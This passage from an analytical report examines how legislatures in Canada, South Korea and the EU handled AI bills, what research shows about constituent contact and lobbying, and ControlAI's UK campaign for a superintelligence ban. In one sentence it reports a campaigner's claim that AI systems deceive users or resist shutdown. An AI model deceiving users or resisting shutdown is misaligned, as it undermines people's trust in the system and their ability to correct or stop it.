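Members also had little chance to catch mistakes. Tegmark told them that thalidomide had caused more than 100,000 babies in North America to be born without arms or legs, and that this led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, most of them outside North America. The agency already existed by then, and one of its reviewers kept the drug off the American market. The true story supports his argument for testing better than his version does, but Hardy went on to his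 next question.

Guilmain also faced less scrutiny than he should have. He said that under the European act, the owner of a small gym who wanted to use AI to correct members' movements would need compliance assessments, record-keeping and human oversight. The act reserves most of those duties for uses it lists as high-risk, and fitness coaching does not appear to be one of them. Michael Cooper, the Conservative who had asked about the law's burdens, did not question the example.

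### No report, and a proposal for a new committee

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appeared before the ethics committee on 5 February 2026, according to its *Evidence, Number 026* (2026). In April the committee's chair, John Brassard, blamed delays to its AI study on competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The committee appears not to have published a report by early December. Canadian committees can ask the government to respond to a report within 120 days, but not to a hearing, so the minister's testimony had produced no formal reply.

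Meanwhile, other committees started their own studies. The Commons science and research committee was studying AI by February (House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence, Number 025*, 2026). The industry committee, which had handled C-27, studied AI in strategic industries. It held its last meeting on the subject on 16 June, with a report due in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), who followed the study for the campaign group Mines Action Canada.

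Three committees of the Senate, Canada's appointed upper chamber, also examined AI. According to a Senate transcript, Leahy, by then at ControlAI, warned the transport and communications committee about human extinction in April. The committee on social affairs, science and technology issued an interim report in June, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), and has until the end of December to finish its work. The human rights committee studied jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination. The summary of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, describes the net effect on employment as inconclusive.

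Six committees in a little over a year have now had much of the same ground to cover, and none has had a bill to examine. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported on 1 December that there was cross-party interest in a permanent Commons committee on AI. Such a committee could save witnesses from repeating themselves, but it would gain real influence over the law only if the government introduced an AI bill and the Commons referred it to the committee.

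### Nineteen bills in South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly assigned AI to its committee on science, information technology and broadcasting, which oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT. Members introduce many bills, often several on the same subject. A subcommittee compares them and negotiates a common text. The full committee then drops the separate bills and proposes a single "alternative".

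In February 2023 a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly merged seven AI bills into one, which would have let companies release AI products first and face regulation later. Civil society groups and the country's human rights commission objected, and this first attempt at an AI law expired with the Assembly's term in May 2024.

The next Assembly started again with 19 bills from both main parties. The committee approved a merged text in late November 2024. The legislation and judiciary committee, which checks most bills for wording and consistency with other laws, cleared it in December. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1. The vote was nearly unanimous even though the president had declared martial law and the Assembly had impeached him in the preceding weeks, which suggests that the committee had already settled the main disputes.

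South Korea's AI Basic Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Eichen divides its rules into three groups: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader obligations on companies (*A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). According to the Stimson Center, a think tank, Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" systems, and Articles 33 to 35 set them for high-impact uses, such as healthcare. A frontier model used in a hospital could fall under both sets of duties (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

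A high-performance system is one trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Its operator may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry. The act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect South Korean users. But the ministry added other conditions to the computing threshold, and when the act took effect on 22 January 2026, officials acknowledged that no existing model met them all.

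South Korean officials presented the safety duties as a world first (Jie, 2026, in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). No other country had put such duties into national law, but similar duties had applied in the EU since the previous August and in California since 1 January.

Enforcement has been deliberately light. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. Park (2026) reports that this period covers fines, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000). According to AlgeriaTech News' *What the Law Actually Says*, the ministry can still inspect companies, order them to correct violations and suspend a service it considers a safety threat. The article lists ignoring an order among the grounds for a fine, but does not list failing to manage risk. A developer with a poor safety plan may therefore avoid a fine unless it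 also disobeys the ministry.

Even so, startups complained that the language was vague and feared that compliance would hold them back, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

| | European Union | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that handled the bill | Internal market and civil liberties, jointly | Industry and technology | Science, ICT and broadcasting |
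| Result | In force from August 2024, in stages | Lapsed January 2025 | In force January 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | None | 10²⁶ operations, plus other conditions |
| Maximum fine under the frontier rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None in force | 30 million won, deferred until at least January 2027 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

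### Did the choice of committee matter?

The three results seem to fit the committees' interests, though they don't prove that a legislature gets the AI law its lead committee prefers. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee helped write a law that bans some uses of AI. South Korea's science committee, which deals with the ministry responsible for promoting AI, produced a law with no bans and small fines.

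South Korea's science committee handled both the merged AI bill that expired in 2024 and the one that passed seven months later. The European Parliament's two lead committees fought for the AI Act in 2023, then voted overwhelmingly to delay part of it in 2026. The committees stayed the same in both cases, so something else must explain the change. Possible explanations include ChatGPT, elections, missing standards and pressure from industry.

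The three legislatures also differed in other ways that could plausibly explain their results, so these cases cannot show how much the choice of committee mattered. Canada had a minority government and tied its AI bill to a privacy dispute. The European Parliament cannot be dissolved early, so a prime minister's resignation could not end its work on a bill. South Korea's parties largely agreed on what they wanted.

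Legislatures also do not choose committees at random. A government that sees AI mainly as an industry will tend to send its bill to an industry committee, and it would probably have written a business-friendly bill anyway. The committee and the law would then match because both reflect what the government wanted. To isolate the committee's effect, researchers would need many similar bills that went to different committees for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a change in referral rules.

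These cases are mainly evidence of how a committee can affect a law once it has a bill to work on. In the European Parliament, the civil liberties committee shared the lead on the bill, so it had a negotiator in the talks when three large governments tried to remove binding duties on foundation models. South Korea's committee was able to replace 19 competing bills with a text that nearly everyone supported. Canada's ethics committee heard more about superintelligence than most legislatures have, but it had no bill to amend.

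## Whether hearing from constituents changes what legislators do

Campaigns about AI often ask people to write to their representatives or phone them. The usual argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Legislators often misjudge what their constituents want.
2. Hearing from constituents corrects the mistake.
3. Legislators who know their constituents' views better act differently.
4. All this applies to AI, and to work in committees.

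Political scientists have good evidence that legislators misjudge public opinion, and some evidence from state legislatures that contact from constituents can change how legislators vote. They have much less evidence that this contact leaves legislators better informed, and almost none about AI or committees.

### How badly legislators misjudge opinion

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 what people in their districts thought about nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans by much more. The gap between the parties also appeared when a Republican and a Democrat described the same district, so differences between districts cannot fully explain it.

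Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain research, quotes an early version of the study as finding that conservative politicians misjudged opinion in their districts by more than 20 percentage points and liberal ones by several. A legislator who makes a 20-point error may believe that 60% of her district opposes a law when only 40% does. A follow-up survey found no sign that campaigning or the election results made politicians' estimates more accurate.

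Congressional aides make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who turn letters, lobbying and research into advice on how to vote. The aides guessed what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates for each state or district, based mainly on a national survey of about 50,000 people.

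Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, yet 91% of the aides underestimated it, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

Only 101 aides from 91 offices took part, a response rate of 9.6%. They resembled senior congressional staff as a whole in most respects, though a larger share worked for Democrats. The estimates of district opinion also contain errors, but these are too small to explain the result. On climate policy, the estimates were usually within about 7 points of separate local polls, and 72% of the aides were off by more than that.

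Aides whose members faced close races mostly guessed no better than aides whose members held safe seats. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information guessed worse. In an experiment within the survey, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of the district if it came from a business than from ordinary constituents.

Neither study asked about AI, and a tilt towards conservative positions predicts little about a subject on which Republicans disagree. According to the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, Alexander Furnas found that officials, lobbyists and journalists all assume that the public agrees with them more than it does. This error is more likely to apply to AI. For example, a member who thinks superintelligence is science fiction may assume that her voters think so too.

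### Whether contact corrects the mistake

Messages from constituents reach the people who advise members. In interviews with Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, aides said their offices log nearly every call, email and letter in a database and count the messages for and against each bill. Aides often include the count when they recommend a vote, and at weekly meetings they tell the member which subjects constituents have raised most.

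A count of constituents' letters describes only the people who wrote. If 300 people in a congressional district write about AI and 290 of them want stricter rules, the office has heard from about 0.04% of the district. Broockman and Skovron suspect that contact from constituents partly explains politicians' errors about public opinion, because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones. More letters from the same sort of people would make those errors worse.

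Kristina Miler, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, found that contact affects which constituents a legislator thinks about. She interviewed more than 80 randomly chosen House members and senior aides and asked who in their districts had a stake in particular issues. They named less than a third of the relevant groups. Frequent contact was the most consistent predictor of which groups they named. If a district's doctors called about healthcare roughly once a month and its hospital administrators never did, the legislator was three times as likely to think of the doctors.

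A few persistent callers can therefore make a member aware that some people in her district worry about AI, but their calls don't show how many do. Miler adds that the people who contact legislators tend to be whiter, richer and better educated than their neighbours.

Few legislators want accurate polling of their constituents. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online summary of their constituents' views. In one experiment 11% did so, and in another 2.3%. Those who looked were presumably the most interested, but they were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

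Legislators also tend to dismiss people who disagree with them. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) describes an experiment in which Bergan and two colleagues showed elected local officials an email about the minimum wage from an imaginary constituent. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought the writer understood the issue less well, was less sincere and was less typical of the community. They were also more inclined to think the email was a form letter. Officials gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue when the email summarised and cited a study. Merely claiming to have read a lot about the issue helped less. The experiment measured what officials thought of the writer, so it cannot show whether a citation would change a vote.

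### Three experiments on real votes

Contact could still change legislators' votes without correcting their beliefs about public opinion. A legislator who gets a phone call learns that somebody in her district cares about a bill and may remember how she voted.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson 2011) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether better-informed legislators act differently. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

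The finding is less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because its strength depends on the number of legislators. New Mexico has 112, so each half had at most 56. Legislators also talk to one another. If one shared her survey results with a colleague who had received none, both might change their votes, and comparing the two groups would then understate the effect.

Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to allow for such sharing and concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. Researchers trying to replicate his analysis later found a coding error, and Coppock (2017) withdrew the conclusion. His corrected model's best estimate was that receiving the results made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill in question. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible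 with the data, ran from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely. The exact size of the effect is therefore too uncertain to rely on much, though the corrected result does not refute the original finding, since Coppock was trying to estimate two effects at once from very few people.

The other two experiments tested messages from constituents. In New Hampshire, Bergan studied a campaign that emailed state legislators in support of a bill on smoke-free workplaces. The emails increased support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues for such campaigns, each legislator received about three emails on average. So few emails may have mattered because a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents and probably hears from few of them.

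Bergan ran the Michigan experiment with Rick Cole in 2011, when a coalition was campaigning for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 phone calls, making sure the groups were similar in party, past votes on bullying and membership of the education committees. A consulting firm then phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office.

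Bergan reports that legislators in the groups assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. This is an intent-to-treat effect: it compares legislators by assigned group, whether or not every planned call got through. Comparing only the offices that took the calls would be misleading, because those offices may have been friendlier to begin with.

Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. He also found no clear difference in the calls' effect by a legislator's party, gender or margin in the last election.

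The Michigan estimate is imprecise too. If about 85% of the state's 148 legislators vote for a bill, a simple comparison of two equal halves has a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can reduce that somewhat. Even so, the effect of the calls may have been only a point or two, or more than 20.

### Twelve points in a committee of 40

If the Michigan result held for a committee of 40 members and constituents called all of them, about five more members (12 per cent of 40) would vote for the bill. That would turn a 22–18 defeat into a 23–17 victory. Calling only half of the members would gain two or three votes. Given the margin of error in the Michigan result, calling all 40 could gain between almost no votes and about nine.

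The arithmetic works only if five members are left to persuade. If 30 of the 40 would have voted for the bill anyway, a gain of five means changing the minds of half the remaining ten. If the committee is split by party, any who switched would have to defy their leaders.

Michigan's bullying bill was an easier case for constituent calls than an AI bill that overrides state law would be. The bullying bill got little news coverage, the parties had not taken clear positions on it, and Bergan and Cole faced little organised opposition. Bergan expects calls to matter less on publicised or polarising issues. The AI bill would attract plenty of coverage, and companies and unions would run their own campaigns.

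Members of Congress also receive far more messages than state legislators do. A member of the House represents more than 700,000 people, over 200 times as many as a New Hampshire representative. *Writing Your Representatives* cites research from 2013 that found congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would have been about 1% of the messages an office received.

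The larger problem is that AI bills in Congress have rarely stalled because of committee votes. House Science approved the CAISI bill unanimously in June 2026, so five more votes would not have helped. The bill stalled because party leaders did not schedule a vote of the full House. The FRONTIER Act stalled earlier, because neither committee had marked it up. Calls might persuade a chair to hold a markup, but the state experiments tested only whether legislators changed their votes on bills that had already reached a vote. A campaign to influence a chair would also need callers from the chair's district.

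The forum post's estimate of what such campaigns would cost has the same problem. Its author estimates that about 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress, and that getting a bill passed there this way would cost about $58 million, which the author would probably pay for a federal version of California's SB 53. These figures come from scaling down the Michigan and New Hampshire results for the size of the national population, then halving them because Congress attracts more lobbying and mail. Both adjustments are guesses, as the author more or less admits. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a bill never gets a vote.

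### Form letters and letters written by AI

Butler, Karpowitz and Pope (2012), in *A field experiment on legislators home styles*, arranged for real people to send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. Some letters asked for help with a problem and others raised a policy question. Offices were more responsive to the requests for help, apparently because of how they organise their staff. Replies don't show how legislators vote, however, and an office can count a policy letter without answering it. *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* has the same limitation, since it reports an experiment on how British MPs answer constituents' policy questions, not on what they do in Parliament.

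Many letters used to be a sign that people cared, because each one took time to write. Email made it easy for a campaign to produce thousands. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that legislators have therefore stopped treating volume as informative and instead consider whether they can trust the source. In a survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on how they said they would respond on prominent issues, while more messages made them less responsive on obscure ones.

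That may be compatible with the result from Michigan, where calls about an obscure bill worked. Bergan and Cole's callers were individual constituents phoning the office, and calls beyond the first 22 added nothing there either. A plausible reading of both studies is that a legislator learns something new from the first few contacts, but by the hundredth identical email learns mainly that somebody is running a campaign.

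Language models make the problem worse, because they can word every email differently. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on subjects such as guns, abortion and policing to about 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. Their paper, *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), reports that legislators answered the human emails only about two percentage points more often.

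Most offices evidently could not tell GPT-3's letters from human ones, or did not try. GPT-3 wrote poorly by the standards of 2026, so they would find it even harder now. Kreps and Kriner measured replies, so their experiment does not show whether AI-written letters change votes. Few legislators at the time had reason to suspect that a machine had written to them. Now that they do, they may trust all email less, including genuine letters from people worried about AI. If so, phone calls and meetings should matter more by comparison, because they are harder to fake. Miler had already found in interviews that personal contact was especially effective on prominent issues.

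### What legislators can learn from opinion on AI

Polls give legislators a fairly clear idea of public opinion on AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

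Congressional aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales even though at least 73% of people in every district were in favour. Public agreement about AI is broad enough that a legislator should be able to guess the majority view in almost any district without reading her mail, but nobody appears to have measured whether legislators underestimate it too.

Polls are a poor guide to constituents' views on particular bills. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might support the original FRONTIER Act for its emergency powers or oppose it because it would override state laws. Polls also give little indication of how many people would change their vote over the issue. Letters and calls can provide both kinds of information, so they may be useful to a member who already knows that her constituents are worried. Some legislators have noticed the worry without relying much on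 letters. Nathaniel Moran, for example, argued that Republicans would need AI safeguards to win in 2028.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on public influence over AI policy. Schiff collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He then tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did, using a statistical model that accounts for the general growth of interest in AI.

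They were. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical upswing, posts by members of Congress rose by 22%. The link depended on what people were discussing:

| Subject | Rise in posts by Congress | Chance of a link this strong if none existed |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics and social effects | 13% | 15% |
| Competition with other countries | 4% | 73% |

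Only the first two results are statistically significant. The link could easily be chance in the ethics category, which is the closest to AI risk because it includes safety along with subjects such as bias and accountability. During the period, ethics went from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half. The public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, so members' growing interest probably came from somewhere other than the public.

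A rise of 22% also amounts to just one and a half extra posts a week from all of Congress, and posting about AI doesn't commit a member to anything. News events may have prompted both groups to post at the same time, as Schiff acknowledges, though a second model that controlled for New York Times coverage gave similar results. The people using the hashtag were not typical voters, and a member could not know whether they lived in her district. The public may well have more influence now, but Schiff's data are all from before ChatGPT, when few voters had strong feelings about AI.

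### Contact and committee work

No known experiment has tested whether messages from constituents about AI risk change what a science committee does. The nearest evidence is Miler's finding that House members were far more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of constituents they had in mind than on behalf of others with just as much at stake. Contact strongly predicted which constituents they had in mind, so a few regular callers might lead a member to ask about AI incidents at a hearing.

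That is plausible, because asking a question takes a member little effort and her party leaders are unlikely to object. But Miler did not randomly assign constituents to call or stay silent. Doctors may call legislators who already take an interest in healthcare and would have spoken up for them anyway.

An experiment on a single committee would be too small to settle the matter. If researchers arranged calls to 20 randomly chosen members of a 40-member committee before an evenly balanced vote, the margin of error would be about 31 points either way, too wide to detect an effect the size of Michigan's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point effect, they would need around 540 legislators. They could reach that number by working with campaigns in many state legislatures at once, since several are now considering similar bills on frontier AI. In Britain they would have to measure something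 other than votes on bills, such as whether select committee members raise AI risk with a minister after constituents write to them about it.

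## Whether briefings by outsiders change what legislators do

Campaign groups, think tanks and companies brief legislators because they want to change the law, but a briefing can also have smaller effects. A legislator may give the subject some attention, for example by reading a fact sheet, or take a public position by signing a statement or sponsoring a bill. Votes and laws are much harder to trace back to a briefing, so most groups report how many people they met and how many signed a statement. Political scientists have tested how briefings affect attention and public positions, but no known experiment has measured whether a briefing on AI affects votes.

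### Emails to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the main experiment on AI policy, which measured attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, sending six versions of the email at random. Two versions gave expert information about AI, with a fact sheet. Two told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly detained because of a facial recognition error. The other two, the control, only described the think tank. One email in each pair stressed ethical effects, and the other stressed the economy and competition between countries.

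Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to more material, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December. That person may have been an aide, and a click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

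Both percentages are increases over the control group's rate, which Schiff and Schiff's abstract and their summary for the London School of Economics leave out. If 5% of control offices had engaged, for example, expert information would have raised the rate to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that would be about 34 extra offices for expert information and 41 for stories.

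Offices in both parties were as interested in ethical effects as in economic ones. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law engaged more, as did those in well-staffed legislatures. A group may therefore find it easiest to get attention where legislators have done least about AI. But the researchers sent their emails a year before ChatGPT came out, when the subject could still be new to legislators.

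### Lobbyists and a staffer

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments on whether briefings persuade legislators to take a public position, which is a bigger step than clicking on a link. The researchers ran the experiments between 2016 and 2018 with lobbyists who were already working on the bills involved.

The first experiment involved 81 members of the lower house in a southeastern state. A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus met 25 of his 29. The other 28 legislators got no briefing. Both men gave the same information about four bills, which the researchers picked at random for each legislator from a list of 16. One bill, for example, would have cut income tax for disabled veterans, at a cost to the state. The researchers then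 recorded which legislators publicly added their names to each bill as cosponsors.

The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, or about one extra cosponsor for every 25 legislators he briefed on a bill. The raw gap was more than 10 points, but the researchers adjusted it because the staffer had by chance been assigned two popular bills unusually often.

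Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only one staffer with one advocate. The staffer had also briefed members of the same legislature in a similar experiment the year before, so the result may instead reflect his skill at briefing.

The other three experiments were about college funding in a northeastern state. In two successive years, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two spending programmes, and sent each legislator a one-page research report on only one of the two. The report made no detectable difference. Legislators tweeted support for a programme 2.4% of the time when they had received the report on it in neither year, and 1.2% of the time when they had received it in both. In the final experiment, the president of a trade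 association emailed some of 196 legislators but not the others, and nobody in either group tweeted.

These three results are weaker evidence than the first, because an outcome may be a poor measure of persuasion when almost nobody responds with or without a briefing. But the researchers had reason to expect tweets, since another team had found an effect on them. According to Camp and colleagues, Christian Grose and three co-authors (2022) found that lobbying legislators' aides raised public support for an education budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner rather than meeting in the capitol building. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. Calls from constituents may have, as they did in Michigan. Neither study found that expertise alone reliably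 changes what legislators do.

These results may not apply to briefing papers for committees, because the experiments left out the people who matter most there. The researchers excluded party leaders because the college's lobbyist would not leave contact with them to chance, and the final experiment also excluded the leaders of key committees. The bills were also mostly finished by the time of the experiments. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while legislators are drafting a bill or amending it in committee.

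### How ControlAI recruits supporters

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, runs the largest effort to brief legislators on AI risk. Its staff write to lawmakers they don't know, ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and invite them to sign a statement. They then encourage those who sign to speak publicly and propose legislation.

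Leticia García Martínez leads this work in the UK. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that the group had no contacts in Parliament when it started in autumn 2024. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians rather than just their staff. MPs made up 42% of her sample and peers 35%. Nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

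Many lawmakers were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. One interrupted the campaigner halfway through her briefing to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, and she has suggested next steps earlier in the conversation ever since. She found that a lawmaker's party mattered less than factors such as a background in computer science or an interest in environmental problems. She also learned to accept when an MP offers coffee, even if the queue is long, because a campaigner who rushes through her points looks like a salesperson.

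The first supporters were the hardest to get. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

The statement is four sentences long. It cites Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It praises specialised AI for its contribution to science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

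The statement is easier to sign than ControlAI's own position, because a signatory attributes the extinction warning to other people and does not have to support a ban. For a Labour MP, the demand for binding rules came from the party's manifesto.

### How many signed, and why

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on the UK campaign. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when briefed went on to sign.

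ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. Even if every one had been a first briefing, a signing rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 of the signatories signed without a briefing or before it began. Some will have heard about the campaign from colleagues. Part of ControlAI's success therefore seems to come from finding people who already agree and asking them to sign.

Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails to UK politicians using ControlAI's online tool, but lgonza's post credits these with only about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made politicians more willing to meet, an effect that a count of direct signatures doesn't include.

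A more serious problem with the 48.5% rate is that it covers only people who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it contacted every UK lawmaker, roughly 1,700 people if the devolved legislatures are included, so only about one in ten can have accepted. Those who did were presumably more interested in AI than the rest. Several of the best-known supporters certainly were: Viscount Camrose is a former AI minister, and Lord Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI years before ControlAI existed.

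Nobody knows how many of these legislators would have taken a similar position without a briefing. Few would have signed this statement without being asked, since they would not have known about it. But AI was constantly in the news during the campaign, and some might have reached the same view from the coverage.

ControlAI could test whether its briefings change what legislators do by choosing at random which half of a parliament to invite first. It plans to work in every G7 country (ControlAI, 2026), so it could do this in each new one. France's two chambers, for example, have 925 members. If 5% of those invited signed and 1% of the others did, the 4-point gap would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the effect would be clear. The gap would underestimate the effect if supporters recruited colleagues from the half not yet invited.

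The number of UK signatories has grown more slowly in 2026, although García Martínez wrote in February that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign had passed 100 supporters by December 2025, after a little over a year, and it added roughly 25 more in the next five months. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. An undated page on ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, gives the same figure. ControlAI may have run out of politicians who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have been busy with the amendments and the bill described below.

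### Eight other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose this and say that ControlAI could comment on a draft. Much of their data on ControlAI comes from ControlAI itself.

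Their figures allow a rough comparison of the campaigns that recruited parliamentarians:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
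| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 or more members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 or more MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

The other two campaigns collected pledges from councillors and from voters.

ControlAI does well in this comparison, but its lead over the People's Pledge depends on the start date. The post's average covers 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began asking for signatures in September 2024. Counting from then gives about 20 months and lowers the average to 6.3 a month. The People's Pledge also recruited only MPs, and got nearly twice as many as ControlAI did.

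The post also appears to overstate ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians, which it puts at 8.9%, ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge in two months. The 8.9% comes from dividing 125 signatories by about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords alone, but 32 of those signatories sit in devolved legislatures. Without them, as it should be calculated, the share is about 6.6%.

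ControlAI had some disadvantages compared with the People's Pledge and Friends of the Earth. Its subject was unfamiliar, and it had no famous backers at the start. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, when polls already showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and its supporters only had to get MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of petition for MPs that the Commons almost never debates.

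The larger difficulty is that the post's comparison can so far show only that ControlAI gathers signatures quickly, not that the signatories will change the law. The Big Ask is famous because the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch and Parliament passed the bill in 2008. The People's Pledge helped to bring about a referendum. The post concludes that ControlAI is among the best uses of money for people worried about extinction, but concedes that it remains to be seen whether ControlAI's support in Parliament will lead to enacted policy.

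### From a signature to a bill

Some supporters have done more than sign. Alex Sobel proposed the shutdown amendment NC12 with ControlAI's help, and peers who support the campaign have raised superintelligence in the Lords. On 8 September 2026 Sobel also introduced a bill written by ControlAI, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK and create powers to monitor and control such work.

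This is the clearest case of ControlAI's work changing what a legislator did, because Sobel would not have had that text without it. He introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Private members' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel argued that his would at least force the government to face the threat.

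Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter asked for much more than the original statement did, so its 70 names may be a better measure than the statement's 125 of how many legislators would publicly support a ban.

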